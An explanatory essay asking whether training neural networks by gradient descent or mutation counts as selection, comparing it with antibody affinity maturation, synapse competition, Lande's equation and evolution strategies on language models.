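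Arthur uses this model to derive three conditions for cumulative selection. An entity has features, such as the letters on the lock, and its state is the set of values those features have at a given moment.

1. The values of the features keep changing, and the changes are random.
2. Some states last longer than others.
3. Changes are rare enough to stay within the error threshold.

Natural selection in a population is then a special case, where the entity is the whole population and its state is a list of its members' traits. Pando also qualifies. Its old trunks die, and new ones sprout within about 40 metres of an older trunk. Because trunks in good soil also last longer, the grove can gradually concentrate where conditions are good.

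The stack of sieves does not meet the first condition, because nothing generates new beads. Arthur says the same of a bare island where many species arrive at once. The species that can live together remain, and their community may look well designed, but sorting the original arrivals is enough to explain it. If new species kept arriving, the process could become cumulative.

Arthur argues that the three conditions are sufficient as well as necessary because the lottery model works without any other assumptions. But the model also depends on each correct letter counting by itself. A lock that holds no letter in place and opens only when all 23 are right lacks this property. If someone turns one of its wheels at random every second, the letters vary, the open state lasts longer than any other, and each change is small, as in Pando. Yet the search takes about as long as guessing whole phrases.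 Arthur could answer that this lock is always above its error threshold. But he defines the threshold as the rate beyond which cumulative selection fails, so the third condition would then assume what it is supposed to guarantee.

### The argument about neural networks

Arthur also applies the conditions to stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, in which each step uses a random sample of the training examples rather than all of them. The entity is the network, and its features are its weights. The random samples make the steps vary. The weights move quickly when they are far from their best values, where the gradient is large, and hardly move when they are close, so good values persist longer than bad ones. A small learning rate η limits the variation. Arthur concludes that the algorithm performs cumulative selection on the weights.

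In a later revision, Arthur concedes the objection that the variation isn't completely random, because the gradient biases it. He thinks admitting biased searches does little harm, and compares them to selective breeding, where people influence how the offspring vary. He also describes the application as "included mostly to stimulate ideas." The February version of the paper fitted machine learning in general into the framework, but the revision fits only some algorithms. Arthur does not offer a worked-out theory of training, but he argues unusually explicitly that training is selection, so it is useful to see where the argument fails.

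A bias toward useful changes shouldn't by itself disqualify gradient descent as selection. Godfrey-Smith points out that neither Darwin's summary of natural selection nor a well-known one by Lewontin requires variation to be random, and that selection can operate even if new variants tend to be useful. (Lewontin's 1983 essay was stricter.) The comparison with breeding fails because gradient descent doesn't choose among variants. A breeder who chooses which dogs to mate influences the litter but still chooses among puppies that differ from one another, whereas the program computes a single change and makes it.

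### A ball rolling downhill

A single weight s with the loss L = ½ks² makes this easy to check. The number k sets how steep the loss is, and the gradient is ks. If the program uses all the data at every step, which practitioners call full-batch gradient descent, the rule is

s → s − ηks = (1 − ηk)s

With k = 1, η = 0.1 and a starting value of 10, the weight goes to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, and approaches zero. The process involves no randomness, and the program never tries a value and then rejects it. Taken literally, Arthur's first condition excludes this process.

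Suppose we relax that condition and require only that the weight vary somehow. The weight meets the second condition because it goes from 10 to 9 in one step but takes six or seven steps to go from 2 to 1. It meets the third if the learning rate is small enough. (With ηk above 2, the weight overshoots zero by more each time and never settles.) But a ball sinking through honey down the side of a bowl also meets the relaxed conditions. It moves quickly where the side is steep and slowly near the bottom, and its equation of motion is the one that gradient descent follows when the steps become very small. A cup of coffee cooling to 20 degrees would meet them too, since its temperature changes fastest when it is furthest from that of the room, yet nobody would say that selection among temperatures cooled it.

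Arthur calls such cases attractors. An attractor is a state towards which a system moves from nearby starting points, such as the bottom of the bowl or s = 0. When he discusses how life and climate on Earth might have come to keep each other stable, he lists cumulative selection and attractors as separate possibilities. This distinction disappears if the recipe covers every system that settles down, so it seems better to keep the word "random" and accept that full-batch gradient descent is not cumulative selection.

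The random samples in stochastic gradient descent do not change this as much as Arthur suggests. In the rigged lottery, the player can get new matches only by redrawing balls at random. In the one-weight example, suppose each gradient has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The gradient still moves the weight towards zero at the same average rate, and the error only keeps it from settling there, leaving it typically about 0.2 away.

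On a more complicated loss, the noise can matter more. Suppose it has two equally deep valleys, one narrow and one wide, and the noise is strong enough to knock the weights out of only the narrow one. The weights will probably end up in the wide valley because that state lasts longer. Arthur's conditions fit this part of the process well, though they explain which valley the weights stay in rather than how they get down into one.

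There is a more mathematical way to argue that training and selection are the same process. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) reports a general law, derived by the biologist Steven Frank, that covers both:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in a set of quantities, such as a network's weights or a population's average traits. The force f gives the direction of improvement, the metric M converts that force into an amount of change, b is a bias, and ξ is noise. For full-batch gradient descent, f is −∇L, M is the learning rate, and b and ξ are zero.

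The equation helps separate the gradient from the noise, but it can't be used to tell where M comes from. In the geneticist Russell Lande's standard equation for selection on traits such as body size, the corresponding term measures how much the members of the population differ in ways they can pass on. If they are all genetically identical, the term is zero and selection changes nothing. A network has no such variation among members, but its weights still move because an engineer has set η to 0.1. Because the two equations share a form, the form can't show whether variants were present together, which is the first of the four tests.

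Gradient descent replaces random draws with directed corrections. In the lottery, suppose an official tells the player whether each wrong number is too high or too low, and the player moves each of them by one in the right direction. All seven will be right after at most 29 corrections, without any random draws. The honest player learns only whether the whole row has won, the rigged player learns which positions are right, and the corrected player also learns which way to move each wrong number. In the February version, Arthur was reluctant to call cumulative selection "learning" because nobody learns French by speaking gibberish to French people until they reply. Gradient descent is more like taking lessons from a teacher who corrects every vowel.

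The four tests give these results when the unit is one row of balls in the lottery and one organism in the two-gene population.

| Case | Variants together? | Kept for effects? | Unit changed? | Later variation shaped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked sieves | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Two-gene population | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rigged lottery | One after another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full-batch gradient descent | No | Nothing kept or discarded | Yes | Each step starts from the last |

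A supporter of selection might instead look for the variants in the random starting weights. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) argues that a new network contains an abundance of weight patterns, and that gradient descent amplifies those that reduce error and diminishes the rest. Selection then has something to act on, because the patterns exist side by side. By Arthur's standards, though, this resembles the bare island more than the rigged lottery, since all the variation is there at the start. To call it cumulative, one would have to show that training also generates new patterns from the ones it has strengthened.

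### What remains without selection

Neander's observation that earlier steps change what later steps can reach fits gradient descent well, since it can apply without selection. Take a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and multiplies the result by w₂. Its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, so the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². Let w₁ start at 0 and w₂ at 0.5. The gradient for w₂ is 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₁, which is zero, because changing w₂ can't affect the output while w₁ is zero. The gradient for w₁ is −1, so with η = 0.1 the first step raises w₁ to 0.1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The gradient for w₂ is then −0.19, and the second step raises w₂ to 0.519. Changing w₂ became useful only because w₁ had already moved, just as one gene variant may be useful only to organisms that already have another.

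This helps explain how training arrives at mechanisms that random draws would almost never produce. Arthur calls an adaptation complex if a random search would take unreasonably long to find it. He notes that the search time depends on the starting point, since a lock with 22 letters already right needs only one more. The string-closing circuit has nine edges. If each edge's weight had to fall within the right tenth of its range, random draws would need a billion tries on average, even if we knew where in the network the edges belonged. Gradient descent can adjust all nine weights together, and each step starts from the result of the last. If the seed already supplied a rough quote detector, there is less left to explain.

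But without selection, the observation no longer supports Neander against Sober. In the two-gene population, A became common because organisms without it left fewer offspring, so the removal of rivals helped make AB likely. In the two-weight network, w₂ began to change because w₁ had changed, and no rival had to disappear. The same is true of ordinary development. Sam learned letters before words, and could read words only because of what the earlier lessons had changed.

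## Selection among antibodies and synapses within one body

The body's defence against infection, unlike Sam's reading, depends on some variants displacing others within a single person. An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular foreign molecule, its antigen, such as part of a virus. People can make antibodies against an enormous range of antigens, including artificial substances that none of their ancestors could have encountered. Immunologists disagreed for decades about how this is possible, and their two answers resemble the developmental and selectional explanations that Sober distinguished.

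In 1930 Fritz Breinl and Felix Haurowitz proposed that the antigen acts as a template, giving the antibody a definite shape that it otherwise lacks. The chemist Linus Pauling later adopted the idea, which immunologists called an instruction theory. It explains each antibody developmentally, as fitting its antigen because the antigen changed it. The theory accounted well for antibodies against artificial substances, but as *Living in a Hostile World* recounts, it did not explain why babies are born with antibodies, or why a second injection of an antigen produces a faster, stronger and longer-lasting response than the first.

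In 1955 the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne reversed the order of events by proposing that the body makes small amounts of many different antibodies before it meets an antigen. *The Quest for Antibodies and Other Acquired Immune Receptors*, a history of the field, describes his proposal that an antigen binds to whichever antibody happens to fit and carries it to cells that make more of the same kind. Two years later Macfarlane Burnet applied selection to cells instead of molecules. In his clonal selection theory, each B cell (the white blood cell that makes antibodies) makes only one kind of antibody and carries it on its surface. When an antigen binds to that antibody, the cell multiplies into a clone, a family of cells with the same antibody. Cells that bind to the body's own molecules die early, so the body does not normally attack itself.

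Burnet had no experimental support for this at first, but he described what would provide it, in a passage that *Toward a molecular understanding of adaptive immunity* quotes. Someone would have to take single cells from an unexposed animal, grow each into a clone, and find that every clone made antibody of one pattern. In 1958 Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg came close to this test. They injected rats with two strains of bacteria and found that single cells made antibody against one strain or the other, but not both. Experiments could settle this dispute, unlike the one between Sober and Neander, because the two theories disagreed about what existed before the antigen arrived.

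### How antibodies improve

Picking the best cells from an existing stock is single-step selection. B cells go further, in a process called affinity maturation (affinity is how tightly an antibody binds its antigen). It takes place in germinal centres, temporary structures that form in lymph nodes and the spleen during an infection:

1. B cells that bind the antigen at least weakly enter the germinal centre and divide.
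2. Their antibody genes mutate at a very high rate.
3. The cells compete for antigen, and for signals from helper T cells, another kind of white blood cell. Cells that bind more tightly collect more antigen and so get more help.
4. Cells that get too little help die. The others divide and mutate again, or leave to produce antibodies or to serve as a memory of the infection.

*Understanding repertoire sequencing data through a multiscale computational model* uses a rate of one mutation per thousand base pairs (the letters of DNA) at each cell division. The modeled stretch of gene has about 400 base pairs, so each division produces 0.4 mutations on average, and about a third of divisions produce at least one.

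Cells can also disappear by chance, without losing a competition. In another simulation, from *Quantitative modeling of the effect of antigen dosage on B-cell affinity distributions*, every cell divides twice per round, whatever its affinity, and the program removes cells at random when they exceed the available space. If 1,000 cells become 4,000 and there is room for 2,500, each has a 37.5% chance of removal at this stage, however well it binds.

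The process is nevertheless effective. In mice, changing one amino acid (a building block of the protein) can make an antibody bind a standard laboratory antigen ten times as tightly, according to *Co-Stimulation of BCR and Toll-Like Receptor 7 Increases Somatic Hypermutation*. *Reconstructing a B-Cell Clonal Lineage* traces one family of antibodies from a person infected with influenza. The researchers worked out the unmutated ancestor and the intermediate antibodies, made them in the laboratory, and found that binding had become 1,000 times as tight.

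Such gains were once puzzling because most mutations that affect binding make it worse. *Optimality of Mutation and Selection in Germinal Centers* notes that early models could produce at most a 15-fold improvement, while experiments showed about 100-fold. As with Arthur's error threshold, a search fails if it loses its successes too quickly. A successful B cell may divide several times without selection in between. At 0.4 mutations per division, only about 14% of its descendants would keep the original sequence after five divisions. *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* found that in mice, cells in such a burst skip the phase of the cell cycle in which mutation happens. They mostly mutate after the last division, so many of the descendants keep the gene that made their ancestor successful.

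Some DNA sequences mutate more readily than others, and antibody genes have more of these mutable sequences in the regions that bind antigen. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* followed the same starting antibody through many germinal centres and found that mutations became common partly because they improved binding and partly because they arose easily. But the mutable sequences were in the genes before the infection began, so the antigen, unlike the error in gradient descent, does not determine which changes occur.

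### One person as a population of cells

Suppose Anna catches influenza, and a month later her blood contains antibodies that bind the virus tightly. The explanation of why she has these antibodies rather than weaker ones is developmental at the level of the whole person and selectional at the level of her B cells. Anna was the same person throughout the month, but she changed because some of her B cells multiplied while others died.

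Sober's test raises no difficulty here. If Anna had caught a different strain, selection would have favoured different cells, and the same Anna would have had different antibodies. Her parents don't matter to the argument because she existed before the infection. Cheng's example of the mouse with sorted sperm illustrates the same point but is imaginary, whereas selection among immune cells happens in everyone who catches an infection.

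Selection still does not explain why a particular B cell makes its antibody. The cell inherited its antibody gene from its parent cell, perhaps with a new mutation. Had selection favoured other cells, this one might never have existed. It is in the same position as organism 4 in Sober's family tree. One can therefore accept the Negative View about each cell and still use selection among cells to explain one of Anna's traits.

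The argument requires that an individual's parts form a population. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* quotes the psychologist David Rosenbaum, who in 2014 described a person as a population of "beings" with no one in charge. By "beings" he meant neurons and systems of neurons that compete and cooperate. This kind of description applies almost literally to B cells, which divide and die separately, but applying it to the brain requires evidence.

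### Selection among synapses

Jerne himself suggested extending the idea to the brain in a 1967 essay, *Antibodies and Learning: Selection versus Instruction*. He observed that biologists had repeatedly used instruction to explain processes that look like learning, then later replaced those explanations with selection. He suggested that the same might happen with learning itself.

The French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues developed a theory of selection among synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another and to muscles. The philosopher Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, describes it as a cycle with two stages. Neurons first form many synapses, largely at random. Activity then stabilises some, and the rest disappear. Changeux wrote in 1985: "To learn is to stabilize preestablished synaptic combinations, and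 to eliminate the surplus."

The clearest evidence for selection among synapses comes from muscle. In a newborn rat, several neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but by two weeks after birth only one does. Selection can also act on whole neurons. In chick embryos, a few neurons connect to the wrong eye, and 80 to 90% of those neurons die early in development.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began the best-known experiments, on kittens, in the 1960s. In a normal cat, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. If a kitten spends its first months with one eye covered, nearly all the cells come to respond only to the open eye. The covered eye loses its connections because the open eye is active. Disuse alone doesn't have this effect, since kittens raised in complete darkness keep roughly the normal proportion of cells that respond to both eyes.

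Synapses may compete for a growth factor that the receiving cell supplies in limited amounts. When experimenters add extra growth factor, the inputs from the two eyes do not separate into their usual bands, and when they remove it, the inputs from both eyes decay. Many computer models represent the competition by keeping the total strength of a neuron's inputs constant, so one synapse can strengthen only if others weaken.

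Gerald Edelman, who had worked on antibodies before turning to the brain, proposed selection among larger units. In his theory, development produces a "primary repertoire" of groups of 50 to 10,000 neurons. The groups in a repertoire are wired differently but respond to some degree to the same stimulus, and experience strengthens the connections within whichever group responds best. *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman's 1993 review, combines this selection with "re-entry", in which groups in different parts of the brain continually exchange signals in both directions. Re-entry is meant to coordinate the groups so that features of an object, such as its colour and movement, are linked without a central controller. Garson knows of no well-documented case of selection among such groups, and notes that Edelman's own evidence concerned synapses.

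### Growing connections where they are needed

Francis Crick attacked Edelman's theory in a 1989 article, "Neural Edelmanism." One of his complaints was that "almost everybody's theory could be called a theory of synaptic selection," since any account of the brain involves some synapses strengthening and others weakening.

Garson answers with an example in which neuron A connects to C, and B connects to D. A and C often fire together, which strengthens their synapse, while B and D do not, so theirs weakens. Neither synapse affected the other. Garson counts a process as selection only if the units affect one another's chances of lasting. The kitten example meets this standard and the four-neuron example does not, so the term excludes some processes.

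Dale Purves and colleagues argued in *Is Neural Development Darwinian?* (1996) that if the brain matured by overproducing synapses and then removing the surplus, the total should fall during childhood. Instead, the number of synapses in the human brain rises from birth to puberty. Garson replies that Changeux and others had in mind repeated rounds of growth and removal, so the total can rise while selection is going on. If so, the total can't show which process is at work, and researchers have to follow particular synapses over time, as they have in muscle.

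Purves thought that the brain mostly builds the connections it needs, and the 1997 "constructivist manifesto" of Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski defended a similar view. On this account, neural activity causes new connections to grow where it occurs, as well as selecting among existing ones. Donald Hebb had proposed a mechanism of this kind in 1949. When one cell helps to fire another, the two cells change so that the first can fire the second more easily in future. Constructivists accept that some growth goes wrong and needs removing. But a synapse that grows because of activity is more likely to be useful than one that grows at random, so less selection is needed.

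Nerve fibres both lose and grow branches in kittens that have had one eye covered. Antonini and Stryker found in 1993 that within about a week, the fibres serving the covered eye were shorter and had fewer branches than those serving the open eye. The fibres serving the open eye had also grown longer, with more branches, than in a normal kitten. Garson concludes that nobody knows whether loss or growth is more common in the brain as a whole.

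### Keeping without copying

Another objection is that synapses do not reproduce, whereas a successful B cell leaves thousands of descendants, any of which can mutate and improve further. Chrisantha Fernando, Eörs Szathmáry and Phil Husbands argued in 2012 that Edelman's theory isn't properly Darwinian for this reason, since strengthening a group of neurons does not produce another group like it.

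Their remedy was to look for something in the brain that does get copied, which they called a neuronal replicator. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017) describes a computer model in which the replicators are patterns of activity. Several small networks each store and recall patterns. The model passes the better patterns from one network to another, and errors in recall and transmission produce new variants. The model shows that such a system could work with components brains are thought to have, but it isn't evidence that brains work this way.

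Garson answers that selection doesn't require copying, at least to give a part a function. Many philosophers hold that a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. This account separates functions from lucky side effects: zebras' stripes may have the function of keeping off biting flies, but not of entertaining tourists. It also explains why the trait is there and allows for malfunction, since a broken part still has the history that gave it its function. Garson argued in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016) that a synapse that lasts because of what it does meets all three requirements. On this view, a function is an activity that helped a trait either to reproduce or to last better than others in its population.

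A function in this sense can be bad for the whole animal. Garson suggests that drug-taking acquires a function when its rewards strengthen it at the expense of other behaviour.

The danger is that too many things will have functions. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson replies that scattered rocks do not affect one another, so they are not a population. The same reply would apply to some synapses. Thompson, Eisenbarth and colleagues suggested in *Synapse Selection Based on Differences in Synapse Turnover* that one kind of synapse can outlast another simply because it breaks down more slowly, which does not require the synapses to affect one another.

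Neander put a harder case to Garson, in which the rocks lie in a pile and grind one another down in the waves. Garson borrows a measure called linkage, the number of pairs that affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 pairs touch, which gives a linkage of 0.4. Where several neurons compete for one muscle fibre, linkage is close to 1, because one neuron's success means failure for all the others. Linkage can be much lower for a whole brain region. Garson roughly estimates it at 0.08 for one part of the hippocampus, and he accepts that such a region is not a population.

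Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, points out that three rocks in a pile can all touch, giving a linkage of 1. Many rocks in a machine that shakes them together have a linkage close to 1. Restricting linkage to competition doesn't help much, since predators and prey also reduce one another's chances, and biologists count them as separate populations. Linkage seems too weak to define a population by itself, although it is still useful for ruling things out.

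Roloff's other objection resembles Sober's argument. Selection can explain why a trait became common if the trait spread by reproduction. But when one thing merely outlasts another, Roloff argues, selection explains only why it is still there, not why it has one trait rather than another. This seems right about a single synapse. As with Anna's B cells, though, selection among the synapses can still explain a trait of the kitten, namely that its visual cortex responds to the left eye rather than the right. If the experimenter had covered the other eye, the same kitten's cortex would have responded to the right eye instead.

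Roloff prefers to attribute functions to synapses indirectly, using an idea from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Suppose an octopus attacks a crab, gets hurt, and retreats from crabs afterwards. Octopus brains evolved a mechanism that strengthens connections leading to successful behaviour, and the connection that causes the retreat inherits its function from that mechanism. On this view, a connection can have a function without belonging to a population of competing connections.

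### The weights of one network

Garson's theory covers only biological functions, but other philosophers have applied similar ideas to trained networks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls training a form of artificial selection and holds that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes training as preserving combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifying those that don't. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) is less sure that language models undergo the relevant kind of selection, but adds that this may not matter, because on some theories learning is enough to give a state a function.

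It does matter for explaining how a mechanism arose. Successive combinations of weights never exist at the same time, but the individual weights do, so we can ask whether they affect one another as Garson requires.

In the first network with two weights, the weights changed independently, although one seemed to displace the other as they moved from 0.5 each towards 1 and 0. The gradient is 4w₁ − 4 for the first weight and 4w₂ for the second, so each depends only on its own weight. If w₂ had started at 5, w₁ would have changed in the same way. The sum of the weights stayed at 1 only because their starting values added up to 1.

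Now suppose that the two inputs are always equal, and that the correct output is 1 when both are 1. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and the gradient for both weights is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1). If both start at 0, each ends at 0.5. If w₁ starts at 0.6 and w₂ at 0, both rise equally, to 0.8 and 0.2. The second weight ends lower than before because the first had already removed much of the error, so error is a limited resource here, like the growth factor. The linkage is 1. But neither weight disappears, and w₁ ends larger because it started larger, not because it was more useful, since equal inputs give both weights the same effect.

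In a large network most weights affect one another's gradients, so linkage is probably high, but Roloff's shaken rocks show that high linkage is not enough for selection. We also cannot assume that whatever survives training did so because it was useful. Biderman and colleagues cite neurons that respond to a single category of image, which once seemed key to understanding networks but turned out to be left over from early training. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on how language models work internally, describes a strong connection that makes a model more likely to follow the capital letters "IN" with "utions." This sequence never occurs in the training text, so the connection increases the loss whenever it affects the output. The note attributes it to networks packing many connections into shared weights, so that useful connections bring harmful ones with them.

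The network with the string-closing circuit is more like the muscle fibres. Gao and colleagues limited the number of weights, so each weight that stayed left one fewer place for the others. They kept the largest weights, but a weight's size depended mostly on how earlier changes to it had reduced the loss. In the table, the units are individual cells, synapses and weights.

| Case | Variants together? | Kept for effects? | Unit changed? | Later variation shaped? |
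|---|---|---|---|---|
| B cells without mutation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B cells with mutation | Yes | Yes | Only by mutation | Yes |
| Synapses on one muscle fibre | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not within one round |
| Synapses growing by Hebb's rule | No rivals needed | Nothing kept over a rival | Yes | Growth builds on earlier growth |
| Weights in ordinary training | Yes, but not always rivals | Nothing need be discarded | Yes | Each step starts from the last |
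| Weights with limited places | Yes | Indirectly, through size | Yes | Yes |

Without such a limit, gradient descent has more in common with constructivism, and even with the template theory of antibodies. Butlin notes that in supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for each training example. That output shapes the existing weights much as Breinl and Haurowitz thought an antigen shaped an antibody. Their theory was wrong because the body can't shape antibodies this way, but a training program can shape weights.

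## Networks trained by mutation and selection

A training program can also improve a network without computing a gradient. It adds a small random number to every weight, runs the altered network on the training data, and keeps the change if the loss is no higher. Otherwise it restores the old weights and tries again. Researchers call this neuroevolution, a name that also covers methods with large populations of networks. The procedure described here literally meets Arthur's three conditions for cumulative selection, because the changes are random.

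When the mutations are small, however, the network follows, on average, the same path as it would under gradient descent. This seems to undermine the distinction between selection and development, since the same path can hardly be an example of both.

### Why the average mutation goes downhill

Very close to the current weights, the loss is almost a straight slope, so a mutation's effect on the loss depends only on how far it moves the weights uphill or downhill. For every mutation that goes downhill and to the left, an equally likely one goes equally far downhill and to the right. The program keeps both, so their sideways movements cancel in the average. It rejects uphill mutations, so nothing cancels the downhill movement. The average step therefore points straight down the slope, along −∇L, even if no single mutation does.

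If the random change to each weight has a standard deviation of σ, the average move per attempt is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, counting each rejected mutation as a move of zero. Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient is (3, 4) and σ is 0.01. The average move is 0.004 in the direction opposite the gradient. Since the gradient has length 5, this move lowers the first weight by 0.0024 and the second by 0.0032. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0008 would take the same step.

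On a slope ten times as steep, the average mutation step would still be 0.004, but the gradient descent step would be ten times as long. To match ordinary gradient descent, the program must sometimes accept harmful mutations. Under a rule borrowed from physics, it accepts a mutation that raises the loss by ΔL with probability e^(−βΔL), where a larger β makes acceptance less likely. It therefore rejects a small harmful mutation with a probability of about βΔL. On a steeper slope, it rejects more uphill mutations, so the average step is longer. That step is −(βσ²/2)∇L, the same as gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

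In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved both results for networks of any architecture. They also noted that "a population of individuals is not required", because the program needs only the current network and one mutant at a time.

In their simulations, a network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a sine wave under the strict rule, which rejects every harmful mutation. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, except for some of the largest weights. The mutations were so small that ten million attempts took the network only as far as a million very short gradient steps. In a deeper network with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. With β set to 1,000, so that some harmful mutations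 survived, single runs barely resembled gradient descent, but their average still matched it. The match also fails if the mutations are too large. The network may still learn by another route, but with even larger mutations it can't learn at all.

The average of many mutation runs can match the result of gradient descent even when no single run does. For a single weight w, the loss (w² − 1)² has two equally good minima, at −1 and 1, and a local maximum between them at 0. If gradient descent starts exactly at 0, it stays there because the gradient is zero. Mutation runs that start at 0 all move away, and about half settle at each minimum, so their average stays at 0. This matters for explaining mechanisms because a circuit belongs to a particular network, and the average may not resemble any network in the experiment.

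### A model closer to biology

The same reasoning can connect gradient descent to natural selection. Imagine a parent that splits into two offspring, each with a small random mutation. One of them becomes the next parent, and the fitter one has the better chance. Sideways mutations cancel as before, so on average the lineage climbs the slope of fitness. The argument assumes:

- a fixed rule that assigns a fitness to each genome
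- a genome made up of a fixed number of continuous quantities
- mutations that are equally likely in every direction
- mutations so small that the slope looks straight
- a population that alternates between one parent and two offspring
- no mixing of genes between lineages

The argument also holds for a larger population if each mutation either spreads to every member or dies out before the next one arises. If many mutations are present at once, it holds provided that sexual reproduction mixes the genes thoroughly. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic start from a population genetics model with strong selection and rare mutations. They prove that a search which keeps the best of many tiny random changes approaches the gradient step as the number of changes it tries grows without limit.

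No real population meets all these conditions. DNA is a string of discrete letters rather than a list of continuous quantities. Some mutations are more common than others, as in the easily mutated parts of antibody genes, and this biases the average step towards the common ones. Fitness can also depend on the rest of the population. When males are rare, for example, having sons is an advantage, but the advantage disappears as males become common, so the slope of fitness changes as the population changes. The model also leaves out the splitting of one species into two.

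A more technical objection is that even this idealised selection differs from stochastic gradient descent in the length of its steps and the source of its noise. The difference in length seems minor, since AdamW also rescales its steps and few people would say that switching to it makes training a different kind of process. The difference in noise is harder to dismiss, because it matters for predicting which of two minima the weights will settle in. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from disagreement among the training examples, so it vanishes once the network fits every example exactly. Mutation noise is equally strong in all directions, whatever the data.

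### What happens without variation

Even where the paths match, the two processes reach each point differently. In the earlier example, the network has one weight, w = 1, and its loss, (2w − 6)², is 16. The mutation program might try 0.9, find that the loss rises to 17.64, and go back to 1. It might then try 1.1, which lowers the loss to 14.44, and keep it. The program has to run the network with the weight 0.9 before rejecting it, whereas gradient descent calculates the slope from the network at w = 1 alone and never runs the other network.

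The steps that gradient descent doesn't take are only possibilities, like the paths a ball doesn't take when it rolls downhill. This is true even if one describes gradient descent as selecting the steepest of all possible small steps.

Russell Lande's equation offers a way to test whether actual rivals made a difference. In its simplest form, it reads:

change in mean trait = genetic variance × selection gradient

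The genetic variance is zero when all members of the population are genetically identical, and the selection gradient measures how steeply fitness rises with the trait. Suppose the wing length of some flies has a genetic variance of 0.04 square millimetres, and each extra millimetre raises a fly's expected number of offspring by half the population average. The mean wing length then grows by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 millimetres per generation.

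Training by mutation, like selection in flies, depends on variation. Its average step is (βσ²/2) times the downhill slope, which has the same form as Lande's equation, with σ² as the variance among the mutants. If σ is zero, every mutant is an exact copy and the weights never change. Gradient descent doesn't need this variance. If an engineer trains twenty identical copies of a network by full-batch gradient descent, the copies stay identical at every step, so the variance among them is always zero. Lande's equation would predict no change, but all twenty networks learn.

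With one weight, we can calculate how much of the movement comes from sorting. When the strict program creates a mutant that differs from the current weight by ε, this shifts the average weight by ε/2. The shift is uphill as often as downhill, so mutation contributes nothing on average. Discarding the worse of the two then always moves the average downhill by half the distance between them. This averages 0.4σ per attempt, which is the entire average step. Sorting therefore accounts for all the progress under mutation and none of it under gradient descent, even if the two paths are the same.

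Whether the network changed under mutation depends on what we count as one network. If each set of weights is a separate network, none of them changed, and the last one inherited its weights, like organism 4 in Sober's family tree. If the whole sequence is one network, it changed, as a network does under gradient descent.

### The price of not computing the gradient

Engineers rarely train large networks by accepting and rejecting mutations, because the gradient takes so little computation. A program runs the network forward to find the error, then works backward to find how each weight contributed to it. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the whole calculation takes about as much as three forward runs, however many weights the network has. It gives a separate correction for every weight. Testing a mutation takes one forward run but yields only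 a single number, the new loss.

In a large network, a random step is also unlikely to be close to the best direction. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that it lies within a given angle of that direction. For an angle of 45 degrees, the chance is one in four with two weights, about one in 134 with ten, and about one in 14 quadrillion with a hundred.

This makes mutation look worse than it is, since a step nearly at right angles to the gradient can still slightly reduce the loss. A better estimate comes from a loss shaped like a round bowl, ½(w₁² + w₂² + …), with d weights at a distance r from the bottom. Gradient descent with η = 1 reaches the bottom in one step. A mutation's movement along the slope typically raises or lowers the loss by about σr, but its sideways movement always adds about dσ²/2. A typical mutation can therefore reduce the loss only if σ is below about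 2r/d. With a million weights, each successful mutation covers only about a millionth of the distance to the bottom, and the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of weights.

Most losses, though, do not curve equally in all directions. If the loss hardly changes in most directions, sideways movement does little harm, and the difficulty depends on the much smaller number of directions in which the loss curves. This may be why methods based on mutation have recently worked on language models with billions of weights.

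### Evolution strategies for language models

These methods, called evolution strategies, use many mutants at once. In each round, the program makes N copies of a network, adds different random numbers to the weights of each, and scores them all. It then updates the original network:

θ → θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Here θ is the original set of weights, ε₁ is the random change to the first copy, and α sets the step size. Z₁ is how far the first copy scored above or below the average, in standard deviations. Low scores are as useful as high ones, because the network moves away from the copies that did badly. The program then deletes all the copies and makes new ones around the updated weights.

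Biologists calculate the effect of selection on a population's average in much the same way, weighting each member's difference from the average by its fitness. Like selection, evolution strategies don't change the network if the copies are identical. But no copy survives, and the new centre is a blend that may not match any of them.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, needed only 30 copies per round to train language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Early work had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with a few million weights at most, so training billions of weights this way had seemed infeasible. The models were trained on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A model with 3 billion weights rose from 10% correct to 60.5%, against 32.5% for the best run of GRPO, a standard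 method that uses gradients to train on rewards. The smallest model rose from 0.1% to 14.4%, whereas GRPO never got it above 0.5%. Qiu and colleagues leave open why so few copies are enough, but suggest that only a small number of directions of change in the weights may matter.

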